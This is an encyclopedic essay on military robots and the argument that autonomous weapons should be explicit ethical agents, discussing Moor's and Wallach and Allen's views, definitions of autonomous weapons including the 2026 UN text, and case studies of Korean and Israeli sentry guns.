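# Military Robots and the Argument That Machines Should Be Ethical Agents

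## The machines and the argument built on them

Military robots are machines that armed forces use to watch, search, defend or attack, either by remote control or without a person directing each step. Many are unarmed. Since about 2000, some philosophers and roboticists have argued that any machine acting on its own where people can die should be able to weigh ethical considerations when choosing what to do. Much of this view's urgency comes from military robots. The two main rival views are that engineers should simply make such machines safe, and that a decision to kill must stay with a person, however well a machine might make it.

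### The machines

A sentry gun is a fixed gun with cameras and other sensors that guards a border or the edge of a base. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman mention a South Korean model meant for hostile intruders near that country's border. Unarmed surveillance robots watch similar areas and alert a guard to what they detect. Armed unmanned aircraft, such as the American Predator, carry missiles, and a crew flies them over a data link, sometimes from another continent. A loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile, circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives and explodes. Bomb-disposal robots are small vehicles with a camera and usually an arm that let a technician inspect or disarm an explosive from a distance. Automatic air defences use radar to detect incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft and shoot them down,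 often with only seconds to act. Anderson and Waxman list Patriot, Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as examples.

These machines differ in how much they do alone. A technician steers a bomb-disposal robot by remote control, while a Phalanx gun, once its crew has switched it to automatic, can detect, track and fire without another command. The weakness of remote control is the link between operator and machine. Around the end of the 1980s, many experimental ground robots trailed long fibre-optic lines to their controllers. Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War* notes that an enemy could disable them with a pair of scissors.

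### The laws of war

The laws of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, rest mainly on the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their additional protocols of 1977. A few of these laws' rules come up often in arguments about armed machines.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objects. Civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and they lose that protection only for as long as they take part. Whether someone is a lawful target can therefore depend on what they are doing, not just on whether they wear a uniform, and what they are doing can change within minutes.

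Proportionality applies after distinction. Even when the target is lawful, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The law provides no formula for weighing the two. Suppose a lone sniper is firing from the roof of an occupied apartment block. Bringing the building down would kill the sniper and perhaps forty residents, and hardly anyone would call that proportionate. If there were also an enemy headquarters in the basement, the answer would be harder, though the number of residents would be the same. The commander has to forecast both the harm and the advantage before the attack.

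Another rule protects people who are out of the fight because they have surrendered, been disabled by wounds or sickness, or been taken prisoner, as long as they attempt nothing hostile. It can therefore become a crime to shoot a soldier who was a lawful target a moment earlier.

Rules of engagement are orders for a particular mission that specify when and against whom force may be used. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids. For instance, the law might allow troops to fire at an armed man approaching a checkpoint, while their rules of engagement require them to shout a warning first.

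These rules appeal to people who want to put ethics into a machine because states have already agreed on them and written them down. The philosopher Colin Allen reported in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that the American armed forces had paid for research into whether autonomous robots could follow the Geneva Conventions.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

A machine can matter ethically without having any ethics built into it. To distinguish such cases, the philosopher James Moor sorted ethical agents into four kinds in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). He restated the scheme for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). His examples are mostly civilian, but each kind has a military counterpart.

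An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's examples range from a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time to the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders. A bomb-disposal robot qualifies for the same reason as the jockeys, because it takes the place of a person whom the work might kill.

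An *implicit ethical agent* behaves acceptably because its designers built ethical considerations, usually safety measures, into its hardware or program. The machine does not represent those considerations. Moor mentions the cockpit alarm that warns a pilot when the ground is too close, and the cash machine that checks the account before it pays out. A military example is a ship's air-defence gun with cut-outs that stop it firing across the ship's own deck, without the gun calculating anything about the sailors there.

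An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose what to do. Moor expects such a machine to handle a variety of situations and to find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. The best-known military example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a research design for a software component that checks each proposed use of lethal force against coded rules and blocks any use they forbid. It is a limited example of an explicit ethical agent. Allen points out that Arkin treats the rules as known and fixed, whereas Moor has in mind general principles that the machine adjusts or interprets to fit the case.

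A *full ethical agent*, such as a soldier, makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something).

Moor advised aiming for explicit ethical agents. He thought full ethical agents were too much to hope for, at least for now, and that stopping at implicit ones would mean being "content with too little". He gave the growing use of Predator drones and "battle bots" near civilians as the reason to take the subject seriously. Other writers use the term *artificial moral agent* for a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them without real-time human input. In this debate, the term means the same as Moor's explicit ethical agent.

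### How the argument arose

The argument began with the question of how to make a machine behave ethically, not with weapons. By Allen's account, a leading figure in artificial intelligence had included that question in a list of topics on which philosophers could help. An AI journal had just invited Allen to write an article. He had worked mostly on animal cognition and did not consider himself an ethicist, so he recruited one, Gary Varner. With Jason Zinser, they published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" in 2000. Allen started from the technical question of whether a computer could carry out Kant's ethics or Bentham's.

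The three also considered a moral version of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. If the judge picks out the machine more often than chance, the machine fails. They saw that this standard might be too low, since people often behave badly.

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, supplied most of the reasoning that later writers applied to war, though they discussed no military machines. Their examples are driverless trains, household robots, and a credit-card company's computer that blocked Allen's card at a petrol station because he had driven from Texas to California without using it on the way. They observed that hundreds of engineers, in separate companies and teams, build the parts of a complex system, so perhaps nobody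 can foresee how the whole will respond to new inputs. A system that does harm in ignorance may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, but that is little comfort to anyone it hurts. They concluded that to keep harm low, a system must be able to recognise the possible harmful consequences of its options and choose accordingly, which is more than product safety has traditionally meant. They added that if there turn out to be clear limits on what artificial moral agents can do, designers should rely less on autonomous systems and bring people back into the decisions.

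Weapons became part of the argument with the book that Allen wrote with Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale. In an article published shortly before the book, Wallach and Allen (2008) rated the chances of six strategies for keeping robots from harming people. One was to keep machines in situations so simple that their designers can predict every consequence. They rated its chances "extremely low", because engineers were already building systems they could not always predict. Another was to keep dangerous weapons away from robots. They judged it "too late" for that, because cruise missiles and Predator drones already existed, and in October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army had killed nine soldiers and wounded fourteen. But they thought there might still be time to restrict which weapons robots carry and where armies use them.

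*Moral Machines* (2009) covers much more than war. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wallach and Allen used the American blackout of 2003, in which control systems shut down power plants and left people almost no time to intervene, to show that the world needs artificial moral agents. Their central distinction is between operational morality, where designers foresee the situations a machine will meet and fix the acceptable responses in advance, and functional morality, where the machine has some capacity to detect what is morally relevant and choose among its options accordingly. This is close to Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit agents. The publisher promised readers military robots with "their own targeting and firing protocols", and the book discusses Arkin's design, although Wallach and Allen preferred to work from what psychologists know about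 human moral judgement.

Military examples became more common afterwards. Wallach, in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, counted lethal weapons in Iraq and Afghanistan among the robots already at work. Allen cited automatic sentries on national borders, but insisted that the issues "go far beyond the battlefield". Allen and Wallach had reached their conclusion from trains and credit cards before they turned to drones. The drones and sentry guns therefore support it only if they share the features that made the earlier cases worrying, above all the ability to choose among options in circumstances nobody foresaw.

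### The argument in four premises

Applied to war, the reasoning can be set out like this:

1. Machines already take decisions on which lives depend.
2. People cannot take all of those decisions for them.
3. Safe design alone does not settle those decisions acceptably.
4. Engineers can build machines that apply ethical considerations at least as well as soldiers do.

Therefore, machines in such roles ought to be explicit ethical agents.

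This argument is a reconstruction. Neither Moor nor Allen nor Wallach presents these four premises as a single argument, and the fourth is stronger than anything Allen and Wallach commit to.

The first premise uses the word "decisions" in a minimal sense. Allen says that machines are selecting among options with moral consequences, without direct human oversight, and he leaves open whether this is "really" decision-making.

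Premise 2 answers the suggestion that a person should make the decision instead. The blackout illustrates one obstacle, which is lack of time. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised another. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argued in 2007 that armies planned to give small groups of soldiers so many robots that nobody could oversee them all. But he doubted that artificial moral agents would arrive in time, so he called for a ban on the robots.

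Premise 3 addresses a different suggestion, that good engineering is enough without any ethics in the machine. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach agrees for simple applications, because designers can anticipate every situation and program a suitable response. But he argues that any robot likely to meet circumstances its designers could not anticipate will need some way to evaluate its courses of action explicitly.

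The argument needs its last premise because it would be pointless to demand machines that nobody can build, and perverse to demand ones that judge worse than the soldiers they replace. Its chief defender is Arkin, who holds, in Allen's summary, that frightened or angry people commit war crimes and that robots would lack those reactions. Wallach said only that artificial agents might turn out to be more moral than people, and he allowed that human moral judgement may depend on something engineers cannot simulate. Moor expected robots to be competent in limited sets of situations, and proposed to test this empirically by comparing a robot's decisions with those of people or by asking the robot to justify them. Military readers of the argument can easily miss his further caution that we might have good reason not to let a robot make a decision even if it were perfectly competent to do so.

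That caution applies to the phrase "in such roles". The conclusion concerns machines that already have life-and-death roles or will have them, and it does not imply that armies should assign those roles to machines. Wallach argued that we should either build moral decision-making into autonomous robots or stop developing them for an ever wider range of activities, including as weapons. For weapons, he favored stopping. After United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2016, he set out a plan for a ban in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM. He based it on the principle that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans, and that even semi-intelligent machines should not. One can consistently think that a machine which selects human targets ought to reason ethically and that no machine should have that job.

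The conclusion also does not require the machines to be conscious. Allen says the question of whether a robot can follow the rules of war is pressing whether or not the robot is conscious, and Moor draws a comparison with a chess program, which plays well without being aware that it is playing. Allen and colleagues wanted machines that act *as if* they were moral agents, and they could agree on this goal while disagreeing about whether a computer could ever have a mind.

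The argument also does not depend on whether machines can have rights or be blamed. Wallach (2010), reading from the last chapter of *Moral Machines*, said that someone who thinks machines can never be punished, and so can never be held to account, may still accept the book's main thesis. Chess programs, after all, win tournaments without getting the credit. Moor says a robot that chooses wrongly has caused the harm, so somebody should repair or reprogram it. The four premises do not settle which person, if any, should answer for a resulting death.

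## What it means for a machine to decide

The first premise is that machines already make life-and-death decisions. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a decision. Allen's minimal sense, selecting among options with moral consequences, covers a torpedo that turns towards the louder of two ships. Most people who hear that a machine "decides to kill" probably imagine something closer to a soldier making up his mind. The phrase also leaves unclear when the machine decides. Several matters must be settled between a sensor detecting something and a weapon hitting it, and a machine may settle one while people settle the rest.

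### The engagement sequence

Military planners often divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone is watching a road at night and its infrared camera finds a warm shape. Fixing the shape means establishing where it is and, as far as the picture allows, what it is, such as an army truck rather than a farmer's. The drone then tracks the truck as it moves. In the targeting step, someone or something chooses this truck for attack, picks the weapon, and checks the choice against the law and the rules of engagement. Engaging means using force. Afterwards, the attackers assess the attack by looking at what they hit. The steps from finding to engaging make up the engagement sequence.

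It can be true to say "the machine decided" at any step in targeting. Software that notices a warm shape has decided that it is worth a look. Software that labels the shape an army truck has decided what it is, and if the label is wrong, a farmer may die, even though a person pulled the trigger. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that which step the machine performs matters a great deal. They worry much less about a machine that follows a target a person has already identified than about one that finds the target and leaves a person to follow it.

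When commanders plan an attack in advance, most of the choosing happens long before a weapon is launched. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) describes how a target passes through NATO's procedure. Political leaders decide which kinds of targets planners may consider. Analysts propose candidates, other staff check the intelligence behind each one, and reviewers formally assess whether it is a lawful military objective. The crew that finally attacks must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. Sari concludes that target selection is a gradual process with no single moment of choice, in which the options are narrowed at each stage, and that armies could in principle hand any stage to a machine.

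Armed forces have already handed over parts of several stages of targeting to machines. Project Maven, an American programme, uses image recognition to pick out objects in video and satellite pictures. Israel's Habsora system reportedly checks details such as whether a suspicious telephone number is at a particular address before it suggests a target. Neither system fires weapons, and Sari classes both as decision-support systems because at least one person stands between their output and an attack. He adds, though, that such systems can reduce that person's part to confirming what the software proposes.

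Operators of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, choose an area and supply a library of hostile radar signals. The Harpy searches the area, compares the signals it picks up with the library, and attacks a match without human approval. The operators have therefore chosen the category of target, but the weapon finds the particular radar. The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon, which require it to select targets without people, make sense only if "selecting" means finding the particular target. If it includes choosing the category, no existing weapon meets them. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, proposes building the definition around the "target profile", the description that an object must match before the weapon will attack it.

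### Approval, veto or neither

A different way to sort weapons is by what a person has to do for the weapon to fire.

Under *human approval*, or "human in the loop", a person must authorise each engagement before the weapon can fire. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition, under which such robots select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". Under *human veto*, or "human on the loop", the weapon fires by itself unless a person stops it. With *no human involvement after activation*, or "human out of the loop", nobody authorises or supervises individual shots.

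Requiring an operator's approval and giving the operator only a veto lead to different results when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, a weapon that needs approval won't fire and the target will escape, but a weapon subject only to a veto will fire.

The line between a veto and no involvement is less firm. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, uses the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a given area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop, even though the commander who switched it on can also switch it off, because once on it selects and engages targets by itself. It treats the difference as one of degree. That seems right, because an off switch gives someone a veto over a particular shot only if they can see what the gun is about to hit and have time to react. Phalanx and Iron Dome both allow for human control, but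 a person watching them reacts far more slowly than the machine.

### The official definitions

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Congressional Research Service (2022) observed that the American definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

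A separate American category, the semi-autonomous weapon, covers weapons meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Including groups makes the category fairly broad. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes guided weapons that release smaller guided munitions over a concentration of targets. Operators choose the group, and each munition selects its own target within it.

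The United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss these weapons, adopted a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed to it, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In the wording that Lundgren and Wood give, such a weapon is "capable of" identifying, selecting and attacking a target with fatal results, all without a human operator stepping in.

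Before the group adopted the text, its chair stated for the record how to read it, in a session that the United Nations transcribed. He said the word "capable" refers to what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for. The group had considered wording based on purpose and declined to adopt it. He also said that a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have determined a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, but inside it if they have chosen only a category and left the weapon to find targets that belong to it. On this reading, the definition covers the Harpy. It probably does not cover a weapon that scatters guided munitions over one tank column picked out by a commander, though nobody has chosen which tank each munition will hit.

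Earlier drafts were looser. Sari quotes one from November 2024 that read "identify and/or select, and engage", so a weapon needed to do only one of the first two things by itself. States also argued over "lethal". The campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted the word removed, arguing that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it. Lundgren and Wood similarly object that the adopted definition covers more than "lethal" suggests, since a system built to shoot only at objects can still kill people when debris falls on a town.

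In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". To meet this definition, a weapon would have to understand what its commander was trying to achieve, which is much more demanding than matching radar signals. The ministry also stated in that document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, a commitment that was easy to keep because the definition was so strict. It adopted a less strict definition in 2022.

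### Too broad and too narrow

Lundgren and Wood, writing in November 2026, find both kinds of definition unsatisfactory. They call the American kind the "standard view", since the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share it, and they think it is too broad. It covers landmines and missile interceptors that armies have used for decades. It does not require a machine, so it also covers combat dogs and arguably soldiers. It might cover a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and posts propaganda at them, since in a sense the chatbot selects and engages targets. Yet it excludes an autonomous weapon that has broken down, because that weapon cannot select anything.

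Lundgren and Wood reject what they call the "demanding view" as too narrow. Besides the old British definition, their main example is Taddeo and Blanchard's, under which an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal, and may also be able to change the rules for changing them. Lundgren and Wood object that an agent must be able to take responsibility for its choices, so no machine outside science fiction would qualify. They also object that a weapon able to rewrite its own program in the field could not pass the legal review that new weapons require, so anyone who accepted the definition would have to ban the weapons before the debate had started. The second objection goes too far, since Taddeo and Blanchard make the ability to change the rules optional, and many ordinary computers change their internal states.

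Lundgren and Wood keep the standard view as a base but repair it in two ways. The weapon must be machine-based, and it is judged by what it can do when it works properly. Lawyers, engineers or philosophers can then add whatever their purpose requires, such as which steps the weapon performs alone and whether it attacks people or only objects. The first repair excludes the dog. The landmine still seems to qualify, which they could accept because they want the base to be broad. Stop Killer Robots was also content with a broad definition, and in 2025 it advised states not to narrow the UN draft any further until they were negotiating a treaty.

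A regulator can accept a broad definition of deciding because the rules can make exceptions, but such a definition makes it harder to argue for ethical machines. If a weapon counts as deciding merely because it fires without further orders, supporters of ethical machines have to explain why some of these weapons should reason about ethics and others should not.

### Four hard cases

A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, perhaps years after a soldier laid it. Nobody approves the explosion or can veto it, so Lundgren and Wood count the mine as autonomous under the American wording. Sari disagrees. In his view a mine typically applies no discriminating criteria and makes no choice between alternatives, so it merely reacts and selects nothing. He is right that a mine does not search or compare, but "no criteria" is too strong. An anti-tank mine that needs the weight of a vehicle to set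 it off will not explode when a child walks across it, so weight serves as a crude criterion. The UN experts have mostly avoided the problem because mines already have their own protocol.

An anti-radiation missile homes in on the signals of an enemy radar. Lundgren and Wood list it among the autonomous weapons, but Sari holds that when a pilot fires it at one particular radar, the pilot has selected the target and the missile only steers. They may be describing different uses of the missile. Sari grants that if the crew widens the settings so that the missile may take any radar of a certain type within an area, it starts to resemble the Harpy. Whether the missile "decides" can therefore depend on how its crew uses it, which fits poorly with a definition based on what a system is capable of.

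Lundgren and Wood cite the engineer Antsaklis, who defines an autonomous system as one with a set of goals and a control mechanism for achieving them. A thermostat set to 20 degrees meets this definition, if one goal is enough, and it can run a boiler all winter without anyone touching it. Nobody would call this judgement, so pursuing a goal without intervention does not show that a machine judges anything.

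A trained combat dog sent into a dark house it has never seen can find a hidden man and seize him without further orders. Its handler may be able to call it off, which amounts to a veto. The dog copes with surroundings that no trainer foresaw, and such a dog arguably came closer to the British standard of 2017 than any machine of that year. Leaving dogs out of a weapons treaty is sensible, but they show that skill at finding people in unfamiliar places can exist without any moral understanding, since a dog does not know that a man who has surrendered is protected.

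### Three senses of deciding

The official definitions do not capture a difference between these cases, because they cover whether a person intervenes, not what the machine does in the meantime. "Deciding" can mean at least three things.

Deciding can mean *executing a rule fixed in advance*, as a thermostat or a landmine does. Each responds directly to what its rule specifies, temperature or pressure, so it has nothing further to work out. Whoever laid the mine made the real judgement, a bet that the next person to step there would be an enemy.

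Deciding can mean *classifying something uncertain in the field*. The machine has to use evidence that may mislead it to infer what it cannot measure directly, such as whether a warm shape is an army truck. The software is still following programmed rules, but when the operator launched the weapon, nobody knew how it would classify this particular shape, and it may classify it wrongly. The dog does something similar by smell and hearing. The Harpy does it in a modest way when it takes a signal as evidence of a hostile radar.

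Deciding can also mean *weighing reasons*. Suppose a soldier knows that a truck is military, then sees a school bus about to pass it. He has to weigh the value of destroying the truck against the danger to the children. A sharper picture would not settle the decision, because he already knows what both vehicles are.

Lundgren and Wood would reserve the word for this last activity. People make choices, they write, while machines have so far only ever "executed processes". *Warfare* likewise puts a weapon that debated the merits of its own actions in a category beyond the three loops, and no existing weapon belongs to it. Philosophers dispute whether a machine ever could. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, a paper about language models, describes a sceptical school which holds that machines can act in accordance with reasons but not *for* reasons. He himself holds that no level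 of ability would settle the matter, because it depends on having standing in a practice where others can challenge you and hold you to account. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine that standing. Moor's explicit ethical agent only needs to use ethical considerations in choosing, which a machine could do even if Fenoglio is right.

The first premise cannot define deciding as merely following rules, because the argument would then apply to landmines. Hardly anyone thinks landmines should be ethical agents, and a mine cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, so it would have nothing to reason about. The premise cannot define deciding as weighing reasons either. *Warfare* reports no known weapon that does so, and a weapon that weighed ethical reasons would already be the kind of agent described in the conclusion.

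So the argument needs the middle sense. Its first premise should be that machines already settle uncertain questions about what is in front of them, that lives depend on the answers, and that no person settles those questions first. This is a substantial claim, but it supports the argument less than it might seem to. "Is that an enemy radar?" is a factual question, and a machine that often gets it wrong needs better sensors or software before it needs ethics. If the radar is next to a hospital, its signal still matches the library, and a weapon that only compares signals still classifies its target correctly, but the comparison takes no account of the hospital. That could be a reason to give the weapon some grasp of what a hospital is and why it matters, but it could equally be a reason to limit where such weapons fly or to make a person look first. The first premise does not favour any of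 these options, so the other premises have to supply the reason for choosing one.

### The people behind the word

Some critics object to any talk of machines deciding, because it hides the people who designed the weapon, bought it, chose where to send it and switched it on. The Geneva Academy opens a briefing on autonomous weapons with a line from the writer G. Chamayou, who observes that when the lethal decision is purely automatic, the only human being one can directly identify as the cause of death is the victim. With a landmine, for example, that would be the person who stepped on it.

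The UN experts' drafts support the critics on responsibility. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft of what became the 2026 agreement, says that the laws of war impose obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Fenoglio reaches a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds, treating talk of machine agency as a category mistake. *Warfare* makes the practical point that a human operator decided to use the weapon.

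Even someone who accepts all of this may need a word for what happens after launch. An operator who launches a Harpy has decided to attack certain types of radar in a certain area, but not the particular radar behind the school, because he does not know it is there. Sari finds the same gap in the law. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and he argues that this duty concerns the actual person or object attacked. The operator therefore cannot fully meet this duty before launch, because nobody yet knows what will be attacked. As Sari reads it, the Red Cross holds that the operator must meet the duty before launch. If Sari is right about what the duty requires, that position would rule out many uses of such weapons.

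The premise can be restated without the word "decision" as the claim that machines already settle questions on which lives depend, with no person settling them first. This rewording does not change the claim or excuse the operator, who knew when he launched the weapon that he was leaving those questions open.

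## Sentry guns and surveillance robots

Sentry guns seem to be the clearest case of machines making life-or-death decisions. They take over a job that soldiers find hard, which is staying alert through hours of uneventful watch. SIPRI (2017), a Stockholm institute that tracks arms, found only three models built for use against people. South Korea began work on the SGR-A1 in 2003, and a team led by Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's defence company, had prototypes by 2006. Israel installed Sentry Tech along the Gaza fence in 2007. The South Korean firm DoDAAM released the Super aEgis II in 2010.

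### From sensor contact to shot

*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that the SGR-A1 has three low-light cameras as well as heat and motion detectors, which together pick up targets about two miles away by day and one mile by night. If something warm moved through the grass 1,400 metres away at night, the machine would be the first to detect it. The Super aEgis II reportedly reaches three kilometres by day and 2.2 at night.

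Software then classifies the shape. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes pattern recognition that distinguishes people from animals and other objects. But SIPRI found that all three guns rely mainly on heat and movement, so they cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms held high in surrender, and the Super aEgis II can reportedly sense explosives under outer clothing. DoDAAM was also reportedly developing software to recognise uniforms.

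If the software finds a person, the machine raises an alarm in a control room. With the SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech, an operator then takes over, studies the video, and challenges the person through the gun's audio equipment. The Super aEgis II can issue the challenge by itself, through a loudspeaker with a range of 3,000 metres, according to StrategyPage (2020), a military news site.

People then decide whether to shoot. The SGR-A1 reportedly needs at least two of them, an operator and a commander. On a Super aEgis II in its usual setting, the operator types a password to unlock the gun and then gives a separate command to fire. The SGR-A1's light machine gun has a range of about 800 metres. Someone spotted 600 metres beyond that range would take about eight minutes to walk into it, which gives the operator and commander plenty of time to decide.

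SIPRI suggests that "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" would be a more accurate name for these guns as armies use them. People decide whether to shoot, but only after the machine alone has decided whether to alert them. If the software mistakes a crouching man for a deer, no alarm sounds and no operator looks. StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) reported that, after a year-long test, South Korea had halted a plan to replace guards along parts of the border because the sensors could not reliably detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. A missed infiltrator could kill the guards, so the machine makes a life-and-death decision before any person does, though the remedy is a better sensor.

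### Whether the Korean guns can fire unaided

Reports conflict on whether the SGR-A1 can fire by itself. Velez-Green collected those that say it can, including one that California Polytechnic State University wrote for the US Office of Naval Research, and statements by Arkin and several news organisations. He also cites the leader of Samsung's team, Myung Ho Yoo, who said in 2007 that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers that the robot could make that decision, but his inference relies heavily on the word "should".

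Samsung denied that the gun could fire on its own. The company told a magazine in 2007 that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". In TribLIVE's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*, a Samsung manager and a South Korean military spokesman said that a person has to decide whether to fire, though the spokesman would not discuss how the army was deploying the guns. Velez-Green points out that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode after the bad press they had already received. But opponents of such weapons had no reason to play the gun down, and Human Rights Watch (2012) called it "a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon" that fires if a human grants the command. The army most likely ran it with human approval, but nobody outside the project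 seems to know whether its software also had an unused automatic mode.

Sources disagree even about where the gun was placed. Army Technology reported a trial at a guard post on the southern side of the demilitarized zone, the buffer strip about four kilometres wide between the two Koreas. Stilwell, a military writer, says the guns were deployed in the zone. SIPRI says South Korea retired the SGR-A1 without fielding it there, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons in the zone. The ban is weak evidence for this claim, because both Koreas have kept machine guns at guard posts inside the zone.

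There is less doubt about the Super aEgis II, which DoDAAM designed to carry out the whole engagement sequence alone. The company's earlier model already offered "Manual/Autonomous Firing", according to Army Guide's *Super aEgis I Robot*. Prospective buyers feared that the newer gun would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DoDAAM then gave it three settings: human approval, human veto, and no supervision. DoDAAM says every user has chosen human approval. Those users reportedly include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which guard air bases with the gun. StrategyPage adds that DoDAAM can change most of the safety features if a customer asks, and that it is unclear whether the gun has ever hit anyone in automatic mode. There is no confirmed case of either Korean gun shooting a person by itself.

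The buyers' choice counts against the second premise, at least for guard duty. They could have had a gun that needed no human operator, but they evidently thought a person could decide in time.

Velez-Green thinks they would be wrong in a real attack. One operator may be responsible for several guns, and waves of attackers at different points could overwhelm someone who has to approve every shot. He argues that a gun that fires unless the operator vetoes it would defend the border better, and that North Korea would be less likely to attack a border it did not expect to break through. This is a serious argument for automatic fire in a mass assault, but a weaker one for *ethical* machines, because soldiers charging a border in large numbers are lawful targets and the gun would have few ethical decisions to make.

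Firing quickly is more dangerous when the situation is unclear, as it was on 3 May 2020, when bullets from a North Korean guard post hit a South Korean one. The journalist Yang reconstructed the South Korean response. Guards felt the impacts at 7:41 in the morning. At 7:56 a battalion commander, who got the report on his way to work, ordered them to return fire. From 8:01 to 8:04 they tried to fire a K-6 heavy machine gun by remote control from inside the post, but its firing pin had broken and three attempts to fix it failed. (StrategyPage identifies this gun as a Super aEgis II; Yang calls it only the K-6 remote firing system.) A regimental commander watching by video ordered the guards to use a lighter gun, which they fired at 8:13, 32 minutes after the impacts. Five minutes later they fired a K-6 by hand on the division commander's orders.

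A working automatic gun might have fired back in seconds. South Korea's military concluded that the North Koreans had fired by accident, in thick fog during a shift change. Yang doubts this in *Three Unresolved Questions About the GP Shooting* because the four bullets landed within a metre or two of one another. The United Nations Command (2020), which oversees the armistice on the southern side, found that both Koreas had violated it. The South Koreans still fired thirty rounds back, but the delay gave officers at four levels of command time to call off the response.

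### Sentry Tech on the Gaza fence

Sentry Tech has a much longer record of shooting people, with a person firing each time. The Israeli army put heavy machine guns in pillboxes a few hundred metres apart, each under a cover that opens before the gun fires. Cameras, radar, ground sensors and aircraft send data to a control room. From there, a soldier aims and fires the guns over a fibre-optic line at people up to about 1,500 metres away. The first reported killing was in December 2008, during an Israeli offensive in Gaza, and operators have shot dozens of people with the system. Israeli sources say that authorisation to fire is complex but can take less than two minutes. They also say that operators mostly fire warning shots, and that people often turn back when they see the cover open.

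The Los Angeles Times (2022) reported that Israel had since put remote-controlled guns in the occupied West Bank, where a shopkeeper said people knew not to open a window or a door. *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026), an article for a left-wing British outlet, relays reports from rights groups and local journalists that the army had mounted such guns on 23 cranes in Gaza and shot civilians with them. Unicef said that a shot from one of these guns hit a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent. If the reports are accurate, human approval did not protect these people, because human operators fired the guns. A machine with its own ethical rules would have helped only if it could refuse an order to fire.

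On 7 October 2023 Sentry Tech failed at the job Israel had bought it for. The Middle East Institute says that at about 6:30 that morning Hamas reportedly used drones to drop explosives into the generators of communications towers and into some of the gun turrets, while jamming blocked communications from the Israeli headquarters responsible for the area. *Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, mentions pictures that Hamas's military wing published of drones landing on generators and observation posts. Before Hamas broke through the fence, it destroyed many of the guns and cut off the duty officers' cameras, according to The Independent's *The ‘kamikaze’ weapons Israel’s soldiers will fear most in Gaza*.

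The second premise is stronger here. Operators cannot approve shots when the communications link is down, and a gun that needed no approval would have kept firing after the towers failed, unless a drone had hit the gun itself. But within hours the attackers were taking about 250 hostages back across the same strip of ground. A gun that treated everyone near the fence as an attacker would have fired on the hostages too, and software that relies on heat and movement cannot distinguish hostages from their captors. Armoured roofs over the turrets, a second communications link and more soldiers nearby would have dealt with much of the problem without relying on the gun to make that distinction.

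### Guards in 2026

South Korea is now replacing border guards with sensors much more than with guns. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the defence ministry plans to cut the troops at guard posts near the zone from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and replace many of them with AI surveillance. The main reason is that the country is running short of young people. *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the first units dedicated to border guarding will start work on 1 October 2027. The computers may not be ready, since Asia Economy found in April 2026 that the ministry had far fewer processors than such a system needs and no centre to house them.

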